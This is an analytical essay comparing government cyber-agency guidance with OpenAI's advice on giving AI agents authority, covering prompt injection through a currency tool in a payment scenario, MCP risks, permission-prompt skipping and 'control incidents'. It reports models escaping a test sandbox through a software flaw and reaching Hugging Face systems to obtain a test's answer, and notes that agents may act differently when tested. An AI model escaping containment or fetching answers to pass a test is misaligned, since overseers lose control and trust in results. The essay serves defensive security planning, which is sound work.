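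If the checks on tools fail, human approval can limit the damage, but it has to cover contracts as well as payments. An attacker could raise the price in a contract and then submit a matching invoice, and a person comparing the two would find nothing wrong. Companies guard against this risk by not letting the same employee set up a supplier and pay it. The agencies' division of roles between agents could provide the same protection.

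Finally, the logs look legitimate because the agent did everything under its own trusted identity, which delays detection. A distinct identity doesn't solve this, since the logs would correctly show that the procurement agent approved the payment. The agencies also recommend recording which tools the agent used and what they returned, which would be more useful. An investigator could then see that the payment followed a strange response from the currency tool. But the money may have left the bank by then, so the earlier limits matter more.

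### The case for low-risk tasks only

The agencies' strongest argument is that nobody can yet reliably establish how often an agent will fail. They point out that test results can change with small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during a test. They conclude that these problems make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

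An incident in July supports this guidance. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the models escaped the test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, and then accessed Hugging Face's systems to get the solution to the test. The Directorate stresses that these were not normal deployment conditions. But OpenAI's containment had a flaw the company had missed, even though it knew it was testing dangerous capabilities.

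A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters, as with Anthropic's browser tests. A company whose agent has processed 1,000 invoices without an error can't confidently rule out an error rate of three per thousand. If nobody attacked the agent during that time, the company also can't tell how it would have handled an attack.

### The case for widening access

This argument only partly undermines OpenAI's position, because OpenAI asks for evidence that the limits work, which is easier to get than evidence that the agent behaves well. A company can test whether its payment system refuses payments above a threshold, and the result doesn't depend on the model. The July incident shows that such tests can miss a flaw, but they are more informative than a long record of good behaviour by the agent.

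OpenAI also says that before a company gives an agent more authority, its security team should write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which actions need approval. The team should confirm that someone has approved the extra authority and that monitoring and recovery can handle it. OpenAI wants companies to practise responding to an incident before they allow broad autonomy.

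The best argument for this approach is OpenAI's warning that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users toward "less governed alternatives". OpenAI gives no data, but the warning is plausible, given how many Claude Code users skip its permission prompts. A company that forbids agents for anything sensitive may find that employees have installed OpenClaw on their work laptops, leaving it with no logs of what the agents do and no easy way to revoke their access. The agencies' own procurement scenario begins with an organisation granting too much access to reduce friction.

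OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it earns more when companies give agents more work. It also holds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, although it accepts responsibility for securing the platforms that providers run. The agencies have an incentive to be cautious because people are more likely to blame them for a breach than for not using agents on work they could have done.

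OpenAI's checklist calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment, but it doesn't mention a new model. This is a significant gap because vendors replace models several times a year, and resistance to injection has not improved evenly from one model to the next. The agencies do include model changes among the conditions to test.

### What counts as low-risk

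The two positions are closer than they seem from the agencies' strictest sentence. The agencies advise "beginning with" low-risk tasks and recommend increasing an agent's independence gradually. They also recommend special credentials for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. In July the Australian Signals Directorate again advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand as assurance matures. The restriction to low-risk tasks therefore seems temporary, though the agencies don't specify what evidence would justify lifting it.

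Government and vendor guidance still differs on jobs like paying invoices. OpenAI treats an invoice agent as an ordinary deployment, provided that routine payments go through and new commitments need separate approval. But an agent that can approve payments is hard to call low-risk, and the agencies' scenario shows what can go wrong with one.

The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A company could apply these criteria to the worst effect the agent can complete by itself. An agent that only prepares payments for a person to approve would then be fairly low-risk, but it would still read contracts and bank details, so it would not be limited to non-sensitive tasks.

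Read strictly, that test also rules out an assistant that searches employees' email and a coding agent that works on private code. These uses are among the main reasons companies buy agents, so many will probably ignore the advice. OpenAI's gradual approach seems better for reversible actions, as long as the company enforces and tests its limits on the agent. The agencies' caution is more persuasive for confidential data, because a disclosure cannot be undone.

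### Whether any of this is binding

Neither document creates a legal duty by itself. The agencies describe their guidance as general material, not legal advice, and accept no responsibility for losses. In its release notice, CISA (2026) urged readers to "read and implement the guidance" but did not say they were required to.

CISA can issue binding directives to US federal civilian agencies, and its alert about attackers who use agents, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), refers to one on security updates. The joint guidance is not a binding directive, but a regulator, insurer or customer could still require a company to follow it, and a court might consider it when deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care. OpenAI's guide is a vendor's advice and has no official standing.

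### Official guidance since May

The agencies have kept using and extending the guidance. Canada published a web edition in July and updated it in September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) has slightly different wording for some of the advice but keeps the restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is little evidence of how many companies follow the guidance, and OpenAI's guide doesn't cite it.

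In its MCP sheet of 20 May, the NSA (2026) advised adopters to proceed with caution. It found that MCP doesn't require a session to be tied to an identity, and that a server the user has already approved can often gain new abilities without fresh approval. MCP's developers have since revised the protocol, but authorisation is still optional. The NSA recommends sandboxing each tool, filtering outgoing connections and treating every tool's output as untrusted. It also tells organisations to scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers, which would help find some of the ungoverned tools that worry OpenAI.

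The sheet came out less than three weeks after the NSA co-signed the advice to avoid sensitive tasks, but it explains how to separate tools that handle health records or national security information from public tools. The NSA evidently expects some organisations to connect agents to such data anyway.

The UK's NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice tells organisations to assess how much autonomy a system needs before deploying it, and to make sure they can halt it immediately. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary, explains that the advice covers even agents that act with no human involved, and calls for stronger controls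 as agents gain more freedom. This approach is closer to OpenAI's sliding scale than to a ban on risky tasks. But the NCSC also set a minimum in an earlier post, which said that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions (quoted in Greenberg, *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*).

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. *Key Practices* advises organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the practices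 the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests.

The practices focus on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. NIST, NSA and CISA count actions caused by prompt injection as directed by an attacker, so these actions alone are not control incidents. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, but a leak caused by a hijacked supplier's email would not.
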